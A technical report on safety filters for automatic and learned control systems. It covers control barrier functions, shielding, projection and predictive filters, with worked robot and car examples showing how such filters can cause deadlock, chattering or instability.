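# Can a fixed safety filter reduce unsafe actions without destabilising multi-agent systems? Evidence from safe-control research

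## The question, and the feedback loop it is about

A safety filter is a fixed rule that checks each action an automatic system chooses before the system carries it out. If the action is admissible in the current situation, the filter passes it unchanged; otherwise, the filter substitutes an admissible one. Engineers build such filters into cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots. Some researchers call them run time assurance, and those who train learning systems often call them shields.

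*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety filter at work in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision avoidance system, which had been on the jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked regardless of why the aircraft was diving. This approach is appealing because the safety guarantee holds for any primary controller, so designers can use one that nobody knows how to verify, such as a neural network.

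The F-16's filter intervened once, in an emergency. A filter around a learned policy may intervene hundreds of times in a single run, or act on several agents at once, and each time it replaces an action, it changes the situation for the next decision. Can such a filter reduce unsafe actions without destabilising the system it protects? *Controlled Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a simulation study, states nearly this as its hypothesis. Most of the relevant theory is older and comes from control engineering.

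### One turn of the loop

Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets to a loading bay. Sensors measure its state (its position and speed). A nominal policy, the controller or learned model that would drive the robot without a filter, uses the measured state to propose an action. The filter compares the proposal with the actions allowed in that state and either passes it or replaces it, if necessary with a prepared fallback such as stopping. The motors carry out the resulting action and the robot moves. The sensors then measure the new state, which the policy uses to propose the next action.

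In symbols, with $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $\pi$ for the policy, $F$ for the filter and $f$ for the physics of the robot:

$$d_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad a_t = F(d_t, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the proposal and $a_t$ is the executed action. Combining the three gives a map from the state at one step to the state at the next. The filter is part of this map, so adding it changes the map at every state where the filter would act.

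Real loops have sensor noise and outside disturbances, and the policy may have memory. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models the loop for an AI agent that remembers, calls tools and switches strategies. The loop has the same structure, but its state also includes the agent's memory and current strategy, and delays enter at several points. The loop does not have to be physical. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot recommends a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The advice broke no rule when the chatbot gave it, but the child's response to it led to harm.

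The rest of this report uses ten terms repeatedly. In the examples, the warehouse robot's policy moves it half of the remaining distance to the bay each second.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the system that, together with the actions, settles what happens next | The robot's position and speed |
| Action | What the system does in one step | A move of 2 m forward |
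| Policy | A rule that turns an observed state into a proposed action | "Cover half of the remaining distance" |
| Constraint | A condition that the state or the action has to meet | Keep at least 1 m from any shelf |
| Closed loop | The system together with the rules that steer it, each result feeding the next decision | Robot, policy and filter running together |
| Equilibrium | A state in which the closed loop stays at rest | In the bay, the remaining distance is zero and the policy proposes no move |
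| Asymptotic stability | Trajectories that start near an equilibrium stay near it and converge to it | Pushed 1 m out of the bay, the robot is 0.5 m away after a second and 0.25 m after two |
| Bounded trajectory | A path that never goes beyond some finite distance | A robot that circles the same shelf for ever |
| Lipschitz continuity | A map's output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input | Two starting points 1 m apart give proposals that differ by 0.5 m, so the constant is ½ |
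| Forward invariance | A system that starts in a set never leaves it | A robot that starts in its aisle and always brakes in time stays in the aisle |

Safety here is formally defined by forward invariance, which is a property of the closed loop, meaning the system together with its controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the property is undefined without a controller. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken any constraint, but no brakes can keep it from hitting the wall.

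### How small corrections add up

Now suppose a wide shelf blocks the robot's straight path. The side facing the robot is 5 m from the bay and the required clearance is 1 m, so the robot can come no closer to the bay than 6 m along this path. It starts at 12 m. The policy proposes a move to 6 m, and the filter allows it. The policy then proposes a move to 3 m. Any step forward would violate the clearance, so the admissible move closest to the proposal is to stay at 6 m. A second later the state is unchanged, so the policy proposes the same move and the filter makes the same correction. The robot stays in front of the shelf indefinitely, even though there is a free path around it.

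The filter did well on each individual decision, leaving one action unchanged and correcting the next no more than necessary. But adding it gave the closed loop an equilibrium that the unfiltered loop did not have.

The opposite failure is divergence, and two perfectly well-behaved modes of operation are enough to produce it. A little arithmetic shows how. Describe a state by two numbers $(a, b)$ and take two update rules:

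- Rule P: $a$ becomes $0.5a + 2b$, and $b$ becomes $0.5b$.
- Rule Q: $a$ becomes $0.5a$, and $b$ becomes $2a + 0.5b$.

Repeating either rule on its own eventually shrinks every starting state to $(0, 0)$, but when the two rules alternate, the state grows without bound. Starting from $(1, 0)$, applying Q and then P gives $(4.25, 1)$, and repeating the pair gives roughly $(19.1, 4.5)$.

A filter creates a pair of this kind, with one set of dynamics while it passes the proposals and another while it corrects them. The state determines which set applies, so strict alternation is a simplification. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, analyse a case that Marchese and colleagues had found in a flexible two-mass mechanical system. The loop is stable both when the filter is idle and when it is active, but the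 complete system diverges because it keeps switching between the two.

A milder form is chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a controller that repeatedly approaches a constraint boundary and is corrected, so that the executed input oscillates. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) says that filters that switch to a fallback only at the boundary are prone to this, whereas filters that compute the closest safe action intervene more smoothly. Safety and stability are separate properties, but chattering can compromise safety as well as comfort. The filter's guarantee relies on a model of the system that may be inaccurate for such rapid changes of input, so the oscillation can lead to the violation that the filter was meant to prevent.

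### What "deterministic" adds

A deterministic filter always gives the same executed action for the same proposal in the same state, so an investigator with a log of states and proposals can rerun the filter and check whether it did what the log shows. Replaying a whole run is harder because the policy may sample its proposals and the environment may be noisy. *Controlled Agentic AI Systems* (2026) therefore requires a complete record and control over every source of randomness, in addition to a deterministic filter.

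A deterministic rule can still be wrong. If an engineer types 0.1 m for the clearance instead of 1 m, the filter will let the same near-collision through every time. A deterministic rule's output can also jump, as it does at a hard threshold. Determinism does not help with stability either, and in the shelf example it arguably did harm, since a random jolt might have freed the robot.

### Fewer violations, and preserved stability

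The question is therefore partly whether the filter lowers the violation rate, meaning the share of time steps or episodes in which the system breaks a constraint. It is also whether the closed loop keeps the stability it had under the nominal policy alone.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) connects this to the distinction between safety and liveness in computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety in 1977 for the correctness of programs. Safety requires that bad things do not happen, and liveness requires that good things eventually do. A robot that never leaves its charging dock is safe, but it never does its work. Forward invariance is a safety property, and asymptotic stability is a liveness property.

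Hobbs and colleagues point out that a region that is stable under some controller is also invariant under it, so a proof of stability also establishes an invariant set, but a proof of invariance does not show that the system converges to anything. Ames and colleagues show that a Lipschitz continuous controller that obeys the barrier condition makes the *safe set* asymptotically stable, so a system that noise has pushed out of the set returns to it. This theorem does not show that the system then reaches its goal inside the set.

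Adding a safety filter often fails to preserve stability. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a filtered system can have extra equilibria, unbounded trajectories and limit cycles (closed paths that the system repeats forever), even when the nominal controller alone would have reached the goal from every starting state. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback*, call a full account of the stability of filtered systems an open problem, even for linear systems with linear constraints. There is therefore no general theorem to settle whether a filter will destabilise a multi-agent system, and the evidence has to come case by case.

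The theory behind the first half goes back to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a set to be invariant under a differential equation. Roughly, at every point on the set's edge, the motion must run along the edge or point inward. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version of his German text. Bony and Brezis rediscovered the result around 1970. In the 2000s, researchers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching introduced barrier certificates, functions of the state that prove that no trajectory crosses from the safe region into the unsafe one. Viability theory, a separate line of work, extended invariance to systems with inputs, where it is enough that *some* choice of action keeps the state inside the set. Control barrier functions combine these ideas.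 Such a function is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and a limit on how fast it may decrease determines which actions are admissible. Earlier conditions of this kind in effect did not let the function decrease at all, whereas the modern one lets the system approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets. For stability, researchers used the Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls along every trajectory. Ames and colleagues argue that control theory had given safety much less attention than stability.

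### Four things that "not destabilising" can mean

The weakest stability requirement is that trajectories stay bounded. Forward invariance guarantees this when the safe set is itself bounded, like a floor with walls. Many safe sets are unbounded, such as the half-plane on one side of a line. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a filter can then produce unbounded trajectories, even when the nominal controller alone would bring every trajectory to the goal. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which this happens in linear systems.

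A stronger requirement is that the system still converges to its goal. The robot in front of the shelf stays bounded but does not converge. If the safe region has a hole, like a floor with a pillar, topology means that at least one starting state will not lead to the goal. According to *Safe Policy Optimization*, the best available outcome is then a single extra equilibrium that is unstable, so even a tiny disturbance frees the system. A few starting points from which a filtered robot gets stuck therefore do not prove that the filter is bad. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) offers guarantees ranging from bounded convergence to uniform asymptotic stability, but these had to be added to the filter.

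A system that settles well in calm conditions may still overreact to a small disturbance. In a flight-control example from *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), the nominal design places the closed-loop poles, which determine how fast the system settles and how much it oscillates, at −6 ± 3i. The poles stay there while the filter is idle. When the filter is active, it keeps the aircraft within its limits but changes the dynamics, and the nominal design's margins against error no longer hold in general. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) notes that the main certificates in the literature show that *safety* survives uncertainty but do not measure how much of the *stability* margin the filter uses up. In a group, the danger is that a disturbance grows as it passes from one agent to the next. If each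 vehicle in a line brakes a little harder than the one ahead, light braking at the front becomes an emergency stop at the back.

The last meaning, that the agents should not block one another, applies only to groups. Agents often share a coupled constraint, which is a condition on their joint state or action. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman and a lead aircraft must never come within 30 m of each other, so what one may do depends on the other. Suppose two robots meet in a doorway and each has a filter that forbids it to close the gap between them. Both stop and neither gets through, which is called a deadlock. Strictly, a deadlock is a failure to converge, but it deserves separate treatment because either robot alone would have passed through the door, so no test on a single robot would have revealed the problem.

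The following sections sort findings by these four meanings, because a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. For example, low-variance actions are weak evidence that a group is working well, since two robots stuck in a doorway also have no variance in their actions.

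## How a safety filter turns a proposed action into a permitted one

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, divides a filter's work into monitoring (testing the proposed action) and intervention (replacing it). The review argues that every filter relies on a fallback strategy for staying safe, even if the filter never executes it directly. The four common designs are gating, projection, masking and predictive filtering.

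The warehouse robot from earlier is standing still in an aisle with a speed limit of 2 m/s. Its policy proposes 3 m/s, and its fallback is to stop. As before, $d$ is the proposal and $x$ is the state. $A(x)$ is the admissible set, which here contains every speed from 0 to 2 m/s. Finding a good admissible set is much of the work in practice, but we assume for now that the engineer has one.

### Gating

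A gate takes the state and the proposal, checks whether the proposal is admissible, and returns either the proposal itself or the fallback action $b(x)$:

$$F(d,x) = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d \in A(x) \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposal of 3 m/s fails the check, so the robot stays at rest, as it would for a proposal of 2.01 m/s. The executed speed therefore drops from 2 m/s to zero as the proposal crosses the limit, and a policy whose proposals hover around 2 m/s will make the robot chatter between moving and stopping.

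A gate works with any yes-or-no test and needs no measure of distance between actions, so it suits actions such as opening a valve, where "almost open" may mean nothing. Its weak point is the fallback action. If the fallback is to stop, the gate will stop a moving robot even when a loaded truck is close behind it, unless the engineer has checked the fallback in every state where the gate might use it.

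### Projection

A projection executes the admissible action nearest to the proposal:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A(x)} \lVert a - d \rVert^2$$

If the proposed speed is 3 m/s, the filter lowers it to 2 m/s. The executed speed equals the proposed speed up to the 2 m/s limit and stays at 2 m/s for any higher proposal, so it doesn't jump as the proposal crosses the limit.

Sometimes this takes almost no computation. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, consider a quantity that must stay at or below a ceiling $C$, such as the temperature in a data centre. They predict its next value as $c + g \cdot a$, where $c$ is the present value and $g$ measures how strongly each component of the action moves it. If at most one such constraint is active at a time, the projection has an exact formula:

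$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g \cdot d + c - C}{g \cdot g}\right), \qquad a^* = d - \lambda g$$

The robot's constraint applies directly to the commanded speed, so $c = 0$, $g = 1$ and $C = 2$. A proposal of 3 gives $\lambda = 1$ and an executed speed of 2. A proposal of 1.9 gives $\lambda = 0$ and passes unchanged. With several active constraints, the filter usually has to solve a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Control barrier functions lead to such programs whenever the action enters the equations of motion linearly.

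*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) states the conditions under which a projection is well defined. The admissible set must not be empty, and the paper assumes that it is convex, meaning that every action on the straight line between two admissible actions is also admissible. Without convexity, two admissible actions can tie for closest to the proposed one. If a robot is heading straight for a pillar, for example, steering 10° left and steering 10° right may be equally close to its proposed action, and the filter then needs an extra rule to choose between them.

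A projection also discards information. Proposals of 2.1, 3 and 30 m/s all become 2 m/s, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. This matters when a policy learns behind a filter, and also for auditing, because an auditor could not tell from a log of executed speeds alone how unsafe the proposals had been.

The most worrying failure is a wrong constraint model, because the filter can still compute an action from it. Dalal and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate $g$ from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. If such a network estimated the robot's $g$ as 0.5 instead of 1, the predicted speed for the 3 m/s proposal would be 1.5 m/s, and the projection would leave the proposal unchanged.

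### Masking

Masking reverses the order by applying the filter before the policy chooses. The filter takes the state and a finite list of actions, removes the forbidden ones, and passes the rest to the policy. If the robot can choose among 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s, the mask removes 3 m/s. The policy then selects the action it ranks highest among the other three, which is probably 2 m/s but could be 0 or 1 m/s.

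Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this preemptive shielding. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, between 0 and 1 flow out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 95 litres would not cause an immediate overflow, but the level could reach 101 before the controller was able to close it.

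The method finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and an environment that may do anything its model allows. The tank's game has 602 states. An algorithm identifies the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, and the mask permits only actions that are sure to lead to another such state. Every state that the shield lets the system reach has at least one permitted action.

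Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a post-posed shield, which sits after the policy and replaces unsafe choices. In its basic form, the shield substitutes an arbitrary but fixed safe action, which makes it a gate over a finite list. If the policy instead submits a ranking of actions, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This version works with a finished policy that was not built to accept a mask.

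*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simplifies the construction with software that generates the model automatically from a grid-world environment and computes the shield once, before training begins. In one test environment, the agent walks on slippery ground beside lava, so an action can have several outcomes. The shield there uses a threshold, chosen by the user, on the probability of ending up in the lava.

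The mask prevents unsafe actions only if its model of the environment is accurate. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres before the controller was allowed to close it. The tank would overflow even though the mask had worked as designed.

### Predictive filtering

A predictive filter accepts an action only if a safe way out still exists afterwards. Suppose the robot has 1.5 m of free floor in front of it. It reaches the commanded speed $v$ almost at once, holds it for one second until the next decision, and can then brake at 1 m/s², so it needs $v + v^2/2$ metres to stop. At 2 m/s it needs 4 m, so it would hit the shelf even though it was within the speed limit. At 1 m/s it needs exactly 1.5 m, so that is the highest speed the filter would accept.

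Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, find this action by optimisation. At each step their filter searches for a plan of $N$ actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert d - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S$$

Here $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and actions, and $S$ is a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, $S$ could be all states in which it is stopped with enough clearance. The filter executes only $u_0$, then plans again from the next state. It would set the speed to 1 m/s in the cramped aisle and 2 m/s with at least 4 m of free floor, as the projection does.

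Model predictive shielding is a switching version of the same idea. It simulates the nominal policy for one interval and a fixed backup policy after that. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the terminal set, the filter permits the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over. Hsu and colleagues explain that the backup is available at that point because the filter verified it in an earlier cycle, before accepting the action that led to the present state. If the system starts in a safe state and the model is accurate, the guarantee carries over from each step to the next.

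The table gives the speed the robot executes when it starts from rest with plenty of free floor. For masking, the proposal is the speed the policy would prefer, and the policy takes the nearest speed still on the list.

| Design | Proposes 1.9 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.1 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Masking (0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
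| Predictive, by optimisation | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Predictive, by switching | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking produces no jump at the limit, but it does produce jumps elsewhere. For example, the executed speed goes from 1 to 2 m/s when the preferred speed rises past 1.5 m/s. The smooth rows are smooth only with respect to the proposed action. A change in the state can move the admissible set, so continuity in the state is a separate question.

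### What "minimal intervention" minimises

Researchers often describe their filters as minimally invasive, but they mean different things by it. For Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield interferes minimally if it forbids only actions that could endanger safety. The "least-restrictive" filter of Hsu and colleagues similarly overrides only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Neither definition limits the size of a correction, so a filter can satisfy both and still replace a proposed speed of 2.01 m/s with a full stop. Wabersich and Zeilinger account for size by minimising the distance between the proposed action and the executed one.

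The filter minimises each correction separately, so the total over several steps can be larger than necessary. In the earlier example, the robot is stuck 6 m from its bay in front of a shelf, and the filter makes the same 3 m correction every second. If the shelf is thin and ends 2 m to either side of the robot's path, the filter could instead move the robot 4 m sideways. That correction would be 5 m, the distance between the proposed point 3 m ahead and a point 4 m to the side. The straight line to the bay would then be clear, and the filter would not need to intervene again. The repeated 3 m corrections total 6 m after two seconds and keep growing, while the sideways move requires only one correction of 5 m.

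The projection misses the detour because it compares only the actions available now. Planning ahead does not fix this by itself, because the predictive filter above checks safety $N$ steps ahead but its objective measures only how far the *first* action departs from the proposal.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, ran a simulation in which this kind of short-sightedness cost the robot its task. The robot has to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. A side pocket offers shelter, and the backup policy is to go there. The study compares three filters:

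- Backup CBF executes the action closest to the proposal that keeps an immediate retreat possible. It left the nominal controller in charge for 28.8% of the steps, and the robot never reached the goal.
- Model predictive shielding, which tests a retreat one interval from now, managed 55.3% and also failed to reach the goal.
- A filter called gatekeeper searches for the latest moment at which the robot could still switch safely to the backup. It managed 87.5%, and the robot arrived.

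With the two unsuccessful filters, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but made no progress. Gatekeeper accepted the trip because the robot can also stay safely in the goal region, so a backup that starts several seconds later can succeed where an immediate retreat would fail. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the nominal action in every state where model predictive shielding does, if gatekeeper's search covers the next interval.

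These figures are averages over five trials in a scenario that suits gatekeeper well, and one of the review's authors helped to develop gatekeeper. The filters also differ in which actions they admit, so minimising one correction at a time does not explain the whole gap. Still, the filter that picked the closest admissible action at every step interfered most often over the whole run.

### Information, computing time and late answers

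| Design | What the engineer must supply | Work at each step | If no answer arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | A yes-or-no test and a fallback | One check | Treat silence as a refusal and execute the fallback |
| Projection | The constraint as a function of the action | A formula or a small optimisation | Needs a separate fallback |
| Masking | A finite list of actions and a coarse model of the environment | A look-up, after a long computation beforehand | Little to go wrong during the run |
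| Predictive filtering | A model of the dynamics, a terminal safe set and usually a backup policy | A simulation or an optimisation over many steps | Continue with the last safe plan |

The entry for gating applies when the test needs little computation. If the test is a long simulation, as in model predictive shielding, gating needs as much computation as a predictive filter.

In the hallway, where the filter had to decide every 100 milliseconds, Kim and colleagues report average computing times of 1.3 milliseconds for model predictive shielding and 10.3 for Backup CBF. Gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds when it tried the switching times one after another and 1.3 when it tried them in parallel. For a more realistic car model with eight state variables and a decision every 50 milliseconds, Backup CBF averaged 27.9 milliseconds and the others less than 4. All of these averages fit within the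 interval, but a real-time system must also meet its deadline in the slowest case, which the averages don't show.

A solver can also finish on time but return no solution because none exists. A projection alone then has no action to execute. Executing the raw proposal would defeat the filter's purpose, and repeating the last action is no safer, because the state has changed. At 2 m/s, an action that was safe a second ago may now drive the robot into the shelf. So a projection needs a fallback, as a gate does, and a rule for when to use it.

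Predictive filters can handle solver failures better because they already have a plan. Suppose the filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger found a safe 20-step plan and executed the first action. If it finds no 20-step plan at the next step, the remaining 19 steps of the old plan still lead to the terminal set, so it solves the problem again with a horizon of 19. If failures continue, the horizon shrinks to zero. The system is then in the terminal set, and the controller for that region takes over. The published algorithm only covers problems that have no solution, but a stored plan would also work when the solver is late, since executing it requires no solver.

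The old plan remains safe only if the model predicted the new state correctly. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for bounded errors by tightening the constraints along the plan, which leaves a margin for correction. In their later *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which the solver may violate for a penalty, so that a solution always exists. These solutions steer the system back towards states where the original filter works, although the system may violate a constraint on the way.

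## Choosing a safe set that the agent can always stay in

The simplest safety filter predicts the next state and refuses any action that leads straight to a violation, but it can intervene too late to prevent one. A car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2·5) = 40 m to stop. Suppose the filter intervenes only if the car would hit the wall within 0.1 seconds. The car covers 2 m in that time, so the filter allows full speed until the car is 2 m from the wall. That is 1.9 seconds after the last point at which the car could have stopped, and full braking now lowers the impact speed only from 20 to 19.5 m/s.

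*Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) uses the term constraint set for the states the designer allows, and warns that there may be no controller that can keep the system inside it. For the car, the constraint set is every state in which the distance $d$ to the wall is at least zero. The safe set has to be a smaller one that the car can stay in, namely the states where $d$ is at least the stopping distance.

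### The barrier condition

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, turned this idea into a condition that a filter can check at every instant. It applies to systems of the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

Here $x$ is the state and $u$ is the action. The term $f(x)$ is how the state changes without any action, and $g(x)$ is how the action affects each part of the state. The car's state is $(d, v)$, its distance and speed, and its action is its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at speed $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so $f = (-v, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$.

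The engineer then chooses a function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For the car, $h = d - v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. An action is admissible if

$$\nabla h \cdot (f + gu) + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ describes how steeply $h$ changes with each part of the state. Multiplying it by the state's velocity $f + gu$ gives the rate at which $h$ changes over time. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing and zero at zero, and it limits how fast $h$ may fall. If $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, a car whose safety margin $h$ is 20 m may reduce it by at most 20 m/s. At 1 m the limit is 1 m/s, and at zero the margin may not shrink. If every state in the safe set has at least one available action that meets the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function.

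This condition keeps the system in the safe set by limiting how fast $h$ can decrease. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the fastest permitted decline is exponential, so a margin of 20 m is still at least 7.4 m after one second and 2.7 m after two, and it never reaches zero. For any other $\alpha$, the system can only leave the safe set by passing through $h = 0$, where $\alpha(h)$ is zero and the condition does not allow $h$ to decrease. Ames and colleagues complete the proof with Nagumo's theorem. Forward invariance then holds for any controller that always picks admissible actions, provided its output is Lipschitz continuous in the state, a requirement discussed in the next section. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, a 2026 paper, still states the theorem in almost the same form.

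The theorem also requires the gradient to be nonzero everywhere on the edge of the safe set. Ames and colleagues point out in their 2019 overview that the 2016 paper used this requirement without stating it. It is easy to violate by accident. For example, a slow vehicle whose action is its speed might use $h = d^3$ and $\alpha(h) = h^{2/3}$, where $d$ is its distance from a wall. Driving at the wall at a constant ⅓ m/s satisfies the condition at every distance, since $3d^2 \cdot (-\tfrac13) + d^2 = 0$, but the vehicle goes straight through. The gradient is zero at the wall, so the condition there becomes $0 \ge 0$ at any speed.

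Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient condition is met, and some controller can keep the system inside the set, then $h$ is a control barrier function for a suitable $\alpha$. The barrier condition therefore doesn't rule out any such set that a controller can protect. The converse can fail for unbounded sets. The 2016 paper gives a counterexample in which the system always stays above a parabola but no $\alpha$ works.

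### The quadratic program

Many actions may be admissible, and the filter executes the one closest to the proposal $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot (f + gu) + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

The condition is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program. With a single constraint and no limits on $u$, it has an exact solution. Write $\eta$ for the left-hand side of the condition at the proposed action, and $q = g^\top \nabla h$ for the sensitivity of $h$'s rate of change to each component of the action. Then

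$$u^* = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } \eta \ge 0 \\[4pt] u_{\text{nom}} - \dfrac{\eta}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\, q & \text{if } \eta < 0 \end{cases}$$

This is the kind of projection that Dalal and colleagues computed for the data centre, but the sensitivity comes from $h$ and the physics instead of a trained network. The formula fails if $q$ is zero when a correction is needed. Mestres and colleagues exclude that case by requiring a *strict* control barrier function, for which every safe state has an action that satisfies the condition with a margin.

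For the car, the rate of change of $h$ is $-v - (v/5)u$. Putting this into the condition with $\alpha(h) = h$ and solving for $u$ gives, as long as the car is moving towards the wall,

$$u \le -5 + \frac{5h}{v}$$

At 20 m/s the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Margin $h$ | Highest admissible acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +10 m/s², more than most cars can manage |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0, so the car may hold its speed |
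| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s², full braking |
| 30 m | −10 m | −7.5 m/s², beyond the brakes |

If the policy keeps proposing 20 m/s, the filter starts braking at 60 m and gradually brakes harder. A gate would start braking at 40 m, with full force.

The function $\alpha$ determines how early the filter starts to slow the car. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, it would start at 80 m, and with $\alpha(h) = 2h$, at 50 m. The safe set and the guarantee are the same in all three cases. A larger $\alpha$ gives the policy more freedom but delays braking until the margin is small.

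### Input limits and recursive feasibility

Finding a control barrier function would be fairly easy if actions could be arbitrarily large. *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints* (2024) explains that some action would then satisfy the barrier condition wherever the action has any influence on $h$. But real brakes and motors have limits, and in some states no action within those limits satisfies the condition. The admissible set is then empty, so the quadratic program has no solution.

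A filter can run out of admissible actions even if every earlier action was admissible. Suppose the engineer replaces the stopping distance with a driving rule of at least 1.8 seconds' headway, so that $h = d - 1.8v$. The policy again proposes to hold its speed. The filter starts to brake 56 m from the wall, where the condition first forbids a constant 20 m/s, and finds admissible actions for the next 0.9 seconds. By then the car is 39 m from the wall at 17 m/s, and the condition requires more than 5 m/s² of braking. The program therefore has no solution, although full braking would still stop the car in about 29 m. This $h$ also counts some states as safe when a crash is already inevitable, such as 38 m from the wall at 20 m/s, where $h$ is positive.

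The headway barrier lacks recursive feasibility, the property that an admissible action now always leaves an admissible action later. The stopping-distance barrier has this property. Under full braking, $u = -5$, the rate of change of the margin $h$ is $-v + v = 0$. Full braking therefore never reduces the margin, so it is admissible in every state with $h \ge 0$, and the filter keeps the car in those states.

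Ames and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2016 simulations of adaptive cruise control, where a car should travel at 22 m/s but keep a 1.8-second headway behind a slower one. The target speed is a soft constraint, which the program may miss for a penalty, and the headway is a hard one. Their first barrier, the headway formula, maintained the headway, but the car exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration and braking because the program did not limit wheel force. They then built a new barrier from how much the gap between the cars would shrink if the leader braked as hard as possible and the follower braked with its maximum permitted force, a quarter of the force of gravity. With this barrier, the car started braking earlier and satisfied both the headway and the force limits.

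Sometimes no permitted input can keep a system inside the set the engineer chose. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives an unstable system as an example. Such a system is easy to construct. Let $dx/dt = x + u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1, and try to keep $x$ between −2 and 2. At $x = 2$, even the strongest correction, $u = -1$, leaves $x$ growing at a rate of 1, so it leaves the set. The engineer has to use a smaller safe set inside the chosen one, which here runs from −1 to 1.

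### Where a valid barrier comes from

For simple vehicles, school physics is enough to find a safe set. In the 2016 paper's lane-keeping example, a car must stay within 0.9 m of the lane's centre with a sideways acceleration of at most 0.3 times gravity. The barrier is the distance left to the 0.9 m limit minus the distance needed to cancel the sideways drift, which is the stopping-distance barrier applied to sideways motion. A car drifting outwards at 1 m/s needs 0.17 m to stop drifting, so it must begin its strongest correction no later than 0.73 m from the centre.

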